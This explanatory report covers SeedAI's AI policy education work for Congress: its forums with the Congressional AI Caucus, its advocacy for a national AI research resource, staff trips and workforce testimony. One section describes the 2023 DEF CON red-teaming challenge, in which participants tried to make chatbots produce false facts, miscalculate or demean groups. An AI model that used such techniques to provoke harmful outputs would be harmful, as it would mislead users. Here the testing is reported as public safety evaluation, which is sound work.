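# SeedAI's AI education work for members of Congress and staff

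## What is SeedAI, and why does Congress rely on outside groups to learn about AI?

SeedAI is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy and on widening access to AI tools and training in the United States. Austin Carson founded it in 2021, after working as a House aide and then setting up the Washington office of the chipmaker Nvidia. Its work for Congress has consisted mostly of events. It held a series of forums called AI Across America with the Congressional AI Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members who bring in experts to inform their colleagues. It also hosted a launch event for a federal task force's plan for a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. In 2023, senators held a series of meetings with outside experts called the AI Insight Forums. In his *Written Comments* to the second forum, Carson wrote that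 SeedAI's educational events had informed "hundreds of lawmakers and policymakers". That is SeedAI's own count, and he did not break it down.

### The shortage of AI expertise in Congress

Members of Congress depend on aides in their own offices and on committees to research issues, draft bills and advise them. Few of those aides can spend much time on AI. Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office* (2026), an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, that House members in October 2026 appeared to employ no one directly whose whole job was AI. Most offices assign AI to an aide who also covers several other subjects. Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative aides. For Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he described aides who arrive with little more to go on than "my boss wants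 to do something on AI".

Carson had said much the same four years earlier. In his talk *Building AI Across America* (2022), on how to approach Congress about new technology, he warned that even aides who love the subject probably lack deep knowledge of it. He said they have prepared for a couple of hearings and sat through some meetings while keeping up with a dozen other things. Many are also embarrassed to ask, he added, recalling his own discomfort as "the AI guy" among people who knew far more. Carson has an interest in describing the gap this way because his organization exists partly to fill it, but Irwin's reporting supports his main point.

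Committee staff have deeper technical knowledge and write briefings that members' personal aides adapt to their boss's priorities. Members who don't serve on the relevant committees get less of this help. The party in power also hires most committee staff, so an election can replace much of this expertise at once. Republicans lost both chambers in the 2026 midterms (Green, *Tom Emmer wins No. 2 spot in House GOP minority*, 2026), so Democrats will choose most of the committee aides for the Congress that opens in January 2027.

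Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to hire an AI fellow for his personal office in that Congress. The fellow will work only on AI, alongside the legislative aide who already handles it. Moran told Irwin that in other offices, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". His committee assignments explain some of the need. Moran has introduced a bill that would make the most advanced AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, but he sits on Ways and Means, Ethics and a select committee on China. Major AI bills don't go to Ways and Means or Ethics, and the China committee has technology staff but cannot send a bill to the House floor.

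Irwin expected other offices to follow Moran, but one fellow in a House of 435 members is a small start. The House does have other specialists, because outside fellowship programs place technologists in congressional offices, but they are a form of outside help.

Congress once had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. Created in 1972, the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee chairs. A board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw the work. The committee that requested a report received it in full, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Republicans under House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money according to Transformer. Policy analyst Zach Graves thinks an equivalent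 would now cost closer to $100 million.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, took up part of the old mission in 2019. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, called that team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. He sees the remaining shortage as a choice, because Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue with them.

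On October 29, 2026, Rep. Don Beyer's office announced an effort to create a Congressional Office of Technology (*Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Two of the five members leading the effort, Beyer and Jay Obernolte, also chair the AI Caucus.

For now, outsiders do much of the teaching, and many of them have something at stake. The people who understand AI best often work for companies that Congress might regulate, at salaries Congress can't match. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, not all of it on AI. Transformer argued that when companies sponsor briefings, the message inevitably suits the company. Hammond gave the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales.

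A nonprofit with technical contacts and nothing to sell has an opportunity to teach Congress about AI, and Carson has presented SeedAI in roughly those terms. He told his 2022 audience that, unlike a company, SeedAI had no shareholders to answer to. But he also wrote in his Senate comments that SeedAI had "partnered with a variety of leading AI companies".

### The Congressional AI Caucus

SeedAI's regular partner in the House has been the Congressional AI Caucus. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, started it in May 2017. In *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, Delaney's office said the caucus aimed to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and to make sure that Americans benefit from rapid innovation. The caucus had the same mission on its website in 2026.

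*Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (Nextgov, 2017) reported that the Congressional AI Caucus, unusually for a caucus, had no clear legislative agenda and mainly wanted to show lawmakers that AI was not evil and could be useful to government and business. A senior vice president from IBM's Watson division attended the first briefing, so industry was present from the beginning. The founders' motto was "Educate then Legislate", according to *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, from Olson's office.

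The caucus can do the first of these but not the second. Committees write and advance bills, while a caucus is an informal group that any members may form around a shared interest. It must register again in each Congress. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*, registration requires only a name, a statement of purpose, a list of officers and an aide's contact details. Caucus leaders legislate as individual members. In June 2026, for instance, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing advanced AI models.

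A caucus also has almost no resources of its own. The Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, explains that a caucus has no separate legal identity and cannot employ anyone, occupy its own office space or receive money from outside groups. Members may lend it their personal aides' time. House members also cannot accept goods or services from private organizations to support a caucus, with limited exceptions, according to a longer report by the service.

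In practice, the AI Caucus relies on a few aides who also have other work. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (February 2026) lists one contact for each of the caucus's four officers. Obernolte's contact is also his contact for the caucus on advanced air mobility. Such a group has reason to want a partner with its own staff to find speakers and organize forums, but the ban on private services means that SeedAI cannot simply do the caucus's administrative work. In its 2022 announcement of AI Across America, the Congressional AI Caucus wrote of working "in conjunction with SeedAI" but did not say who would do or pay for what.

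The four officers are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Doris Matsui of California and Republicans Obernolte of California and Michael McCaul of Texas. The caucus lists all four as chairs, and their registration covers the Congress that ends in January 2027.

Beyer now helps lead a second group with a similar name. On November 19, 2026, Rep. George Whitesides' office announced the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Whitesides, a California Democrat, chairs it with Beyer and Moran. Smalley, in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), counted 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. This caucus does intend to push legislation, with bipartisan bills on AI safety and on responses to security incidents. It also plans to have AI developers, independent experts and government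 officials brief lawmakers, which adds to the demand for outside teachers.

### Austin Carson's route to SeedAI

Carson saw the shortage firsthand during about six and a half years working on Capitol Hill, where he was last McCaul's legislative director, running the office's work on bills. According to Stanford HAI's biography *Austin Carson*, he co-founded the Congressional Tech Staff Association, a group for aides who work on technology, and co-led two caucuses, on cybersecurity and on high tech. He had therefore helped run the kind of informal group that SeedAI would later work with.

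In 2022 the AI Caucus's co-chairs, Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez, announced McCaul and the California Democrat Anna Eshoo as vice chairs. The same announcement introduced AI Across America and named SeedAI as the partner. Carson's familiarity with McCaul and with how caucuses work probably helped the very young nonprofit win that role, though McCaul was not acting alone.

After leaving the Hill, Carson became executive director of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank (some biographies call it the Technology Freedom Institute). In an interview for TheBridge's *Profile*, a directory of people in technology and politics, he said that knowing what aides find helpful or frustrating about outside groups was "invaluable" to his work there. He described the job as combining expertise from the technical sector with legal and philosophical analysis, then translating the result for policymakers.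 The job also involved advocacy. In his talk *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government* (2025), Carson said he began campaigning around 2017 for an amendment on language models to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law to which members often attach smaller measures.

Carson then spent three and a half years at Nvidia, where he built the government affairs department. He said in 2022 that he had decided the most useful thing such a company could do in Washington was to educate. Congressional offices had good reason to call Nvidia, because few other companies could explain so much of the field. Carson estimated that its computing platform powered 80 to 90 percent of all AI training.

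Two experiences at Nvidia shaped the new organization. One was a project with the University of Florida that combined investment in computing, data and teaching, then spread the curriculum to community colleges and institutions serving minority students. It persuaded Carson that AI development did not have to stay where it had started. The other was the volume of requests from congressional offices. Carson said he wanted to answer them with material built around the offices' needs, even when it did not benefit "any individual entity", which is hard to do from inside a company. He joked that he had "jumped off of a gravy train" to start a nonprofit and would not advise it. The account of his motives is his own, though the career he describes matches the biographies.

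### Founding and mission

SeedAI launched in October 2021, according to TheBridge. That date fits Carson's remark in October 2022 that the organization was about a year old, and his later remark that it began a year before ChatGPT. In 2025, he recalled that when SeedAI started, people in Washington thought AI was too narrow a subject and asked why he did not set up a general technology nonprofit instead.

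SeedAI has 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of American charities, so it may educate officials freely but lobby only within limits. Carson has treated this status as an advantage with congressional offices because it makes it easier to tell them that SeedAI bases its opinions on its research and will change them if someone has a reasonable objection.

SeedAI's stated mission was always broader than teaching Congress, and it centered on spreading the benefits of AI. Carson told the Senate that he had founded SeedAI out of concern that those benefits "would be concentrated in the hands of a few", as he believed had happened with earlier technologies. He proposed working directly with communities so that people in every region and income group could use AI and influence how others build it. His comments list five kinds of activity, from a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference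 to, in last place, educational events for lawmakers. Red-teaming means testing AI systems by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm.

SeedAI's description of itself has changed over time. The 2022 Congressional AI Caucus announcement described it as a "nonprofit advocacy organization" that would remove barriers to entry by giving a diverse workforce local access to tools, experts, powerful computers and data. A 2023 festival listing, SXSW's *Inkling obo SeedAI*, added responsible development and broad public education about AI, and gave the goal as addressing "inequity in access to technology, funding, and education". By April 2026, Labocine's profile *SeedAI* put policy first, describing SeedAI as working to make AI policy meet "the real needs of communities across the country" while advancing American leadership in the world.

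The change is in emphasis, with policy now more prominent. Carson had already spoken of American leadership in his Senate comments, and the 2026 text still mentions communities, explaining the name SeedAI as a reference to cultivating broad participation in AI. The business directory ZoomInfo went further in June 2026 and listed educational programs for government officials among SeedAI's main activities, though a directory entry is weak evidence of how an organization sees itself. Stronger evidence is a $1.5 million grant that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended, which Good Ventures describes as paying in part for a "policy shop" to handle requests from policymakers. Carson had received the same kind of requests at Nvidia.

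Meanwhile, SeedAI has continued its community work. For its *AI Ready America Workshop Report*, it brought together about 100 experts for two days to discuss how the whole country could prepare for AI. The National Science Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the workshop. The first session covered state and local coordination.

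## What events has SeedAI run for Congress, and with whom?

SeedAI's first project with Congress was AI Across America, which the Congressional AI Caucus called an "ongoing core initiative" when it announced the forums in 2022. The copy of the announcement on Vote Smart, a website that collects politicians' public statements, has no exact date, but the Caucus wrote it before the June 2 launch.

The project was meant to teach Congress about AI and also to help bring AI education, training and research to communities across the country. The Caucus's co-chairs said they wanted to "educate our colleagues", support federal and state efforts and create opportunities at home. They planned to explore first and then announce "lines of effort and potential outputs" for that Congress, which ended in January 2023. Carson's later summary of the first year lists four host cities but no such outputs.

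Carson said in the announcement that a poll SeedAI commissioned from Morning Consult had found that "Americans of all political stripes" wanted the federal government to invest in a more diverse AI workforce and in local AI research and training. He gave no percentages, sample size or question wording, so it is hard to know how broad the agreement was. The finding also supported the project SeedAI was about to run.

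### The first AI Across America forums

The Caucus, SeedAI and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) hosted the kickoff in the San Francisco Bay Area on June 2, 2022. TheBridge invited its readers to join Representative Anna Eshoo, one of the Caucus's two new vice chairs, and a group of researchers, business leaders and advocates.

The invitation listed 16 organizations, 14 of them companies: Amazon Web Services, Applied Intuition, Autodesk, CrowdAI, DataRobot, Google, MassMutual, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir, Riiid Labs, Scale AI and ServiceNow. The other two were the California College of the Arts and Black in AI, a group for Black people working in the field. These are the organizations the hosts expected, and actual attendance may have differed.

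The program included off-the-record breakout discussions on five topics:

- equity in AI
- how communities and AI startups support each other
- what communities need in order to build AI
- the people and tools needed to test AI
- AI in the public sector

In his October 2022 talk, Carson said the kickoff introduced two federal efforts: a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the proposed shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. Attendees included government officials, company representatives, policy analysts, students and startup founders, some of whom had helped write the federal plans. SeedAI told them that the federal government was preparing to invest heavily in building and testing AI, and that communities had a new chance to take part.

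The second forum took place on the South Side of Chicago before that October talk. Carson said in the talk that the Stanford forum discussed what the technology industry had done about its known problems and where it had failed, while the Chicago forum discussed what local people had experienced, which local efforts were working and what well-meaning outsiders got wrong. One speaker in SeedAI's Chicago video, whom the transcript does not name, talks about preparing "my district" for AI and sounds like an elected official. Another tells listeners that they are at the best age to experiment, so the audience probably included students.

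Much less is public about the forums in Houston and Washington. Carson told the Senate in 2023 that SeedAI had held them during the project's first year, but he gave no dates, agendas or attendance figures and didn't name any members of Congress who attended.

Carson and the Caucus also described their roles a little differently. The Caucus had said it would bring the experts together, while Carson wrote that SeedAI "convened" the forums and partnered with the Caucus on the program. Because the Caucus has no staff of its own, SeedAI probably did most of the organizing.

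By the time of those comments, SeedAI was expanding the project under a new name, Hack the Future, and was planning events in Tulsa, Houston, Cleveland, Chicago and other cities. The Tulsa event was meant to combine red-teaming with practical uses of AI and introduce promising projects to local funders. Carson did not mention the Caucus as a partner in this phase.

### Briefings and a trip for congressional staff

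In early 2023, SeedAI hosted a launch event for the final report of the NAIRR Task Force, the federal advisory committee that designed the proposed National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The White House science office and the National Science Foundation led the committee. The law firm Akin Gump's notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), is dated January 24, which suggests the event took place in late January or soon after.

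The event is known from Carson's Senate comments, which don't mention a venue, speakers or any members of Congress. It may have been for the wider policy community as much as for lawmakers. SeedAI also advocated for the plan. In the same comments, Carson said SeedAI had "long espoused" the NAIRR's approach and asked Congress to provide the full $2.6 billion the task force wanted.

The clearest example of a lesson for Congress is a primer that the AI Caucus held with IBM and Carson at the end of March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Axios, 2023). The invitation described "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is", how widely people were using it and what it could do, and included the line "We aim to remedy that in Congress".

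The Caucus ran this event and brought in Carson, among others, to teach. Axios did not report how many lawmakers or aides attended, or how Carson and IBM divided the work. At the time, IBM wanted rules based on the risk of each use of AI, and one of its vice presidents stressed that consumer products such as ChatGPT carried very different risks from IBM's work.

Congress also heard about AI from organizations other than SeedAI. That same month, IBM took part in an AI panel at a New Democrat Coalition Action Fund retreat, along with the software company SAP, two technology trade groups and the nonprofit EqualAI.

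In August 2023, SeedAI paid for congressional aides to visit DEF CON in Las Vegas, where it was helping to run a public red-teaming challenge. A travel filing with the U.S. House of Representatives lists the dates as August 11 to 13. The trip is the best-documented event SeedAI has arranged for Congress, because House rules require aides to get approval for privately funded trips and disclose them afterward.

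SeedAI invited aides from both parties, including people who worked for Democrats Ro Khanna, Doris Matsui and Lori Trahan. On the Republican side, it invited a lawyer from the House majority leader's office and staff from the Science and Foreign Affairs committees. Several of the invitees, including two chiefs of staff, were senior enough to shape what their bosses did.

The House form asks sponsors to explain each invitation. SeedAI usually connected the member's work to one of the conference's "villages", areas devoted to particular kinds of hacking. For example, it suggested the biohacking village for Matsui's aide because Matsui belonged to a caucus on medical technology. But SeedAI reused much of the wording. It gave the same reason, about protecting power grids and water systems, for inviting aides from the offices of Trahan and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. So the explanations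 are weak evidence that SeedAI tailored the trip to each office.

Some people on the list may not have gone. Capital News Service's *Congressional Travel Explorer* confirms that an aide to Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, made the trip. ProPublica's *Privately Funded Travel by Suzan K. DelBene (D-Wash.)* confirms that an aide to DelBene went too. The House Ethics Committee also approved travel for Kelly's chief of staff.

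Trips of this kind were becoming more common. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted about 80 privately funded congressional trips in 2023 that listed AI as a purpose, up from 24 in 2022 (*Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI*, 2024). It had already counted 89 for 2024 when it published those figures, and more than two dozen aides were due to attend Stanford's AI boot camp for Congress the following month.

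Later in 2023, Carson spoke at the second Senate AI Insight Forum, which was hosted by Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, not by SeedAI. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists Carson as a speaker alongside the investor Marc Andreessen, the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others.

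There is no clear public record of a SeedAI briefing or workshop for members of Congress or their staff in 2025 or 2026. SeedAI may still have been in contact with them, since part of its grant from Good Ventures was for answering policymakers' requests, which can happen in private calls and meetings.

### South by Southwest

Members of Congress are easier to find at SeedAI's programs at South by Southwest (SXSW), the annual technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. These events were public, and the members attended as speakers.

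SeedAI's 2023 program, *AI for the People*, ran from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. on March 11, a few weeks before the Caucus's primer. According to TheBridge, whose chief executive spoke on one of the panels, it aimed to bring policymakers together with the festival's technology crowd. Robin Kelly and Michael McCaul, Carson's former boss, joined Carson for a conversation called "How Congress is Building AI Policy from the Ground Up", which was scheduled for 25 minutes.

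The rest of the day covered startups, community colleges and local AI development. Speakers came from the Small Business Administration, the University of Texas at El Paso and the White House science office. A federal affairs lead at Amazon Web Services spoke about preparing community college students for AI careers. Houston Community College and AI Village, a group that organizes AI hacking at DEF CON, ran a two-hour activity called Prompt Detective. It overlapped with Kelly and McCaul's scheduled remarks, so attendees could not stay for all of it and also hear them.

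The following year, SeedAI used the Hack the Future name for a full day of panels and networking at the festival. SXSW's *Hack the Future* description advertised policymakers, technology companies, creators and future AI workers but named no members of Congress.

SeedAI also held a smaller gathering in Washington on September 24, 2024, with the Washington AI Network, which produces events and a podcast about AI policy. The "HAippy Hour" was timed to coincide with a symposium held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Carson and Elham Tabassi, the institute's chief AI adviser, spoke to the guests. The hosts named many notable guests but identified none as a member of Congress, and the evening seems to have been mainly for networking.

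SeedAI returned to Austin in 2025 with a larger congressional lineup. A Wilson Center notice advertised Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House's AI task force. It also listed senior people from the National Science Foundation, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the research group FutureHouse and companies such as Anthropic, Meta, Salesforce, Uber and Accenture.

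The notice is undated, but SXSW's schedule listing, *AI x Competitiveness*, includes Lieu on a SeedAI panel on March 9, 2025, with a Qualcomm executive, a *Fortune* journalist and the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Anyone with one of the festival's main badges could attend.

That panel was part of a day-long program called SeedAI House. SXSW's *Roma*, the venue's schedule, also lists sessions on economic opportunity, open innovation and deepfakes. Not every policy session included a lawmaker. For example, SXSW's *AI x Open Innovation* lists speakers from Meta, the Chamber of Commerce and SeedAI, with Tammy Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network, as moderator.

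Haddad also interviewed Rounds at SeedAI House for her organization's podcast. Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, appeared in the same episode. In Washington AI Network's *Sen. Mike Rounds Predicts AI Could Cure Cancer in Five Years* (2025), Rounds said that researchers using AI could cure most cancers within five years, while Nunn talked about farming and competition with China. Both used the event to present their views and promote legislation. They may have learned something from the other guests, but nobody has described a separate briefing for them.

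The Washington AI Network had worked with SeedAI before, so it wasn't an independent observer. Bloomberg Government's *Tech-Focused Republicans Talk AI, DOGE, DeepSeek at SXSW Summit* (2025) independently confirms that Rounds and Nunn were in Austin. The published evidence that Lieu was there is the advance notice and the schedule.

### AI Across America in 2026

SeedAI has since revived the AI Across America name for regional events. Its website for the series has pages for Atlanta, Baton Rouge, Birmingham, Nashville, Oxford and Salt Lake City. The Nashville and Birmingham programs focus on what each state can do to develop and use AI.

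The Nashville event was scheduled for May 18, 2026. The Nashville Health Care Council's *AI Across America* lists the council as a partner, along with JPMorgan Chase, the Nashville Entrepreneur Center, the University of Tennessee, Vanderbilt's AI Law Lab and the startup organization Launch Tennessee. The working agenda began with Tennessee's AI action plan, then turned to health care, startups and computing infrastructure. One 45-minute session covered state and federal coordination on research and workforce spending. The agenda named no federal lawmaker, even for that session. The three speakers it named all worked in health care or health technology.

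SeedAI's *AI Across America* gives a fuller program for Birmingham, dated October 14. SeedAI's partners included the University of Alabama, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, an Auburn University center and the state's economic development partnership. Carson was due to moderate a panel on using AI to speed up research. Two members of the Alabama House, Mike Shaw and Ben Robbins, were on another panel with the state's chief AI officer on putting AI governance into practice. Other speakers included an Alabama Power executive, who was on a panel about what communities gain from AI infrastructure.

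State officials have found other uses for SeedAI's work. *AI Ready Arkansas Hub* (McDonald, Fowler and McGough, 2026), an April 2026 presentation about a planned state center for coordinating AI programs, showed the logos of organizations from a SeedAI workshop report. The organizations were included as examples of trusted networks that could help people adopt AI.

Neither the Nashville nor the Birmingham program lists the Congressional AI Caucus as a host or partner, or any member of Congress as a speaker. Members could have attended anyway or taken part in another city. But the series no longer looks like the Caucus initiative it was in 2022, and its website now calls it "a SeedAI project". Of the four Caucus leaders who announced the original forums, only McCaul is still an officer.

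## What did SeedAI teach lawmakers, and how?

No slides or lesson plans from SeedAI's congressional briefings appear to be public. The best sources on what it taught and how are Carson's account of his method and the written statements SeedAI gave the Senate in 2023 and 2024.

### Carson's method

In his October 2022 talk, Carson advised people explaining a new technology to Congress to first find out what their listeners already know and how much more they need to know, then work out what they stand to gain from learning it. He thought everyone in a decision-making job judges new information by some shortcut of this kind, and that using it is the easiest way to approach a complicated subject.

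Carson sorted congressional aides into three rough groups. One group, the enthusiasts, loves technology and is glad to meet any expert. A speaker has to share their excitement, or at least understand it, without assuming they know much. Carson said he had often wrongly assumed they did, because he thought about AI all the time and forgot that nobody else did.

Other aides like to learn but take on more than they have time for. They need a working knowledge of the technology and a way to use it in their current work.

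The rest are indifferent. Carson thought a speaker could still reach them with a good argument and an obvious benefit, but he saw no need to bring a company's director of research to the meeting, because that much detail might not help.

The benefit could be for the member's district, the member or the aide's own career. Carson also suggested asking what the committee and party leaders wanted and what others in the same state were doing. SeedAI's DEF CON invitations fit this approach.

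Carson cared a lot about making a point easy to grasp. He used to tell company lawyers that an explanation had to be accurate, but listeners first had to see quickly what it was about and what it meant for them. A long list from a marketing document would lose their attention.

He showed his audience a 90-second SeedAI video as an example. It explains that AI is not magic but a reflection of the people who make it, then warns that AI is becoming too expensive for small players and public programs to keep up. It ends by calling for local investment. The video is easy to follow, but it moves quickly from explaining AI to promoting SeedAI's goals for the country.

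Carson also recommended finding people in a member's district who were already doing the kind of work the member wanted to support. This takes more effort than bringing in a local employee of a trade association's member company, but it can reveal useful connections. In his example, Shell was using AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance while community college students worked on the same problem, and someone could introduce them.

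To reach many offices at once, Carson advised working through groups that already bring people together, such as the AI Caucus and the Congressional Tech Staff Association. He wanted outsiders to bring these groups something new and usable, not just hold a meeting and offer to be "a resource." He had heard that offer so often that he banned colleagues from making it.

He was optimistic about how much this could achieve. Few people in Congress had settled opinions about the newest AI systems, so he thought a patient teacher could sometimes get around partisanship. He also thought small changes to the law, such as which agencies take part in a program or how they test a system, could have large effects while the field was young. He was speaking from his own experience and gave no measure of what aides had learned.

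### The National AI Research Resource

SeedAI advocated for the NAIRR in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Research on advanced AI takes a lot of computing power and data, and many capable researchers and entrepreneurs have little access to either. To address this, the NAIRR Task Force recommended sharing both nationally, along with software, testing tools, teaching materials and technical support. Users would reach all of this through one portal, though the resources would come from many places.

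Carson liked that last feature, and in his 2022 talk he proposed a central facility connected to many regional testbeds where people could build and test AI systems. The testbeds could provide most of the computing power, and Congress could pay for them through programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded semiconductor manufacturing and research.

Carson's reasons were partly political. A single national facility could set off a fight over billions of dollars, like the one over JEDI, the Pentagon's abandoned cloud computing contract. With a network, supporters could tell members that a site might go to Alabama, for example. Carson said that people he respected disagreed with him about spreading the sites so widely.

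Carson also had a technical reason. The White House had just published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Carson broadly agreed with the principles but thought they were hard to apply without somewhere to test AI in realistic settings. He said some people thought the NAIRR was incompatible with the Blueprint, because they expected a large company to end up controlling it or expected it to fund the wrong research.

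Carson described a panel held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was writing guidance on AI risk. The speakers agreed that where and how people used a system mattered most. One then said they would never agree to validate a large language model, and another thought the results would be out of date by the time anyone finished. Carson was alarmed that the discussion moved on. A testbed would give safety researchers, companies and public agencies a place to work on the problem together, and local businesses could use the same computers to develop products.

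In his 2023 comments to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, Carson made this the second of three recommendations. The others were to work directly with communities and to build open platforms where more people could try AI. He also proposed a larger role for the NAIRR in AI safety. It could let approved researchers study models too risky to release publicly, help government agencies, universities and companies share confidential information, and collect what outside auditors learned about AI systems.

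The task force estimated that the NAIRR would need $2.6 billion over its first six years. Carson thought the cost would probably be higher because generative AI was developing quickly. He asked Congress to provide all the money at the start, outside the annual spending process, as it had done for semiconductors. He also predicted that each dollar would produce about as much economic and security benefit as a dollar spent under the CHIPS Act, but he gave no calculation to support this.

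SeedAI's next statement to the Senate gave two conflicting costs. Wilson (2024), in *Testimony of Denzel Wilson, Grassroots Program Manager, SeedAI*, correctly gave the task force's estimate as $2.6 billion over six years, but the conclusion asked for "$2.6 billion a year for six years", or $15.6 billion in total. This was almost certainly a slip, since nothing else in the testimony supports the larger sum. But it appeared in the list of requests, the part a busy aide was most likely to read.

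Wilson also reported that the National Science Foundation had launched a pilot version of the NAIRR in January 2024 with 12 other federal agencies and 26 partners outside government. As of September 2024, the pilot was running, but the full resource lacked the money it needed. Congress had not passed the CREATE AI Act, the bipartisan bill that would formally authorize the NAIRR.

### Red-teaming at DEF CON

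SeedAI's most hands-on lesson came from the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. Red-teaming normally takes specialist skills, but people use chatbots in plain language, so almost anyone can try to make one fail. SeedAI wanted to find out whether a large, varied crowd could test chatbots usefully.

SeedAI organized the challenge with AI Village and Humane Intelligence, a group that evaluates AI systems and led the design of the tasks. Wilson described a first pilot with Houston Community College students at South by Southwest in March 2023. This was probably the Prompt Detective activity at SeedAI's program there. In a second pilot that June, Howard University students learned how to expose bias, security weaknesses and other potential harms in AI models.

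According to SeedAI's press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire, 2023), 2,244 people tested language models over the main event's two and a half days. The models came from eight companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Wilson's testimony lists all of these except Meta. Scale AI built the software that participants used.

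Each person sat at one of 156 laptops and had 50 minutes to complete as many of the 21 challenges as possible. One challenge was to make a model get a calculation wrong. Others were to make it describe an invented sea or mountain range as real, produce false information about a political event, or claim that one group of people was worth less than another. Independent judges reviewed successful attempts and awarded points.

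The organizers based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which let policymakers connect a general principle, such as protection from discrimination, with something a model had written. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models, or nearly eight per person. They sent and received 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the figure in the release's headline.

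SeedAI drew two lessons from the event for Congress. One was that public red-teaming usefully supplements companies' own testing but cannot replace it. The other was that people from different backgrounds notice different problems, especially ones related to their own lives. Carson had reached a similar conclusion before the event. In his 2022 talk, he guessed that he had never considered 20 to 40 percent of the concerns people raised with him about AI.

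The first lesson has stronger evidence than the second. The challenge showed that thousands of people could take part in this kind of testing, including 220 students and others whom SeedAI and its partners brought to Las Vegas. But neither the press release nor the testimony compares what different groups found, so they do not show that a more diverse crowd finds more flaws than an equally large crowd of security experts. They also do not show that companies made their models safer as a result of the testing.

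Members of Congress were also meant to learn from the exercise. Business Wire said the AI Caucus had supported it and would receive "educational programming based on the exercise", but did not say what the programming would cover. The aides who traveled to DEF CON could see the challenge for themselves. There, Carson spoke on a panel with Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, about why Congress and the White House were supporting AI red-teaming. The conference listing presented the challenge as a model for making AI safer by teaching more people about it.

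Carson told the Senate that he wanted to repeat the exercise around the country, using open-source models so that it would not depend on particular companies. Communities could test models online, and public leaderboards would show which models did best on the problems that mattered to those communities. This would give open-source developers a reason to compete on safety.

### Preparing workers

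Denzel Wilson, who joined SeedAI in 2023, testified about jobs and training before a Senate subcommittee on employment and workplace safety on September 25, 2024. After losing a job in the Houston oil and gas industry when COVID-19 hit, Wilson enrolled in an AI program at Houston Community College and became the first person in Texas to complete an associate degree in applied AI.

Carson had advised finding people who were already doing what a member wanted to support, and SeedAI sent one of them, Wilson, to speak to the members. Wilson mainly argued that community colleges and historically Black colleges have many students who can do well in AI if they get tools, money and contacts. Wilson also argued that employers should stop requiring four-year degrees for entry-level AI jobs that people can do without one, because training programs are of limited use if graduates cannot apply for the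 work.

Wilson cited SeedAI's own programs to support this. Its Hack the Future series had held nine events and reached more than 250 students, not counting the much larger crowd at DEF CON. SeedAI had also given more than $90,000 in small grants to students and clubs at nine colleges and universities, about $10,000 per institution.

These numbers measure how many people SeedAI reached, but not how many found jobs or what they learned. Wilson acknowledged that small grants were not a long-term answer. SeedAI was moving its effort to national networks that could reach far more students, including a consortium led by Miami Dade College with community colleges in Houston and the Phoenix area.

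In the testimony, Wilson asked senators to support two bills besides the CREATE AI Act. The Expanding AI Voices Act would help minority-serving institutions expand AI research and teaching, and the Workforce for AI Trust Act would train people from several disciplines to make AI systems safer and fairer. Wilson also offered to bring Hack the Future to the senators' states, which fits Carson's advice to show each office what it would gain.

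### The defense bill amendment

Carson's fullest example of explaining a technical risk to members of Congress is a defense bill amendment he first pursued at TechFreedom, about four years before SeedAI was founded. In his 2025 talk, he said he and a colleague had noticed developers starting to connect early language models to large data streams and use them to make recommendations. They worried about what would happen if the military did the same.

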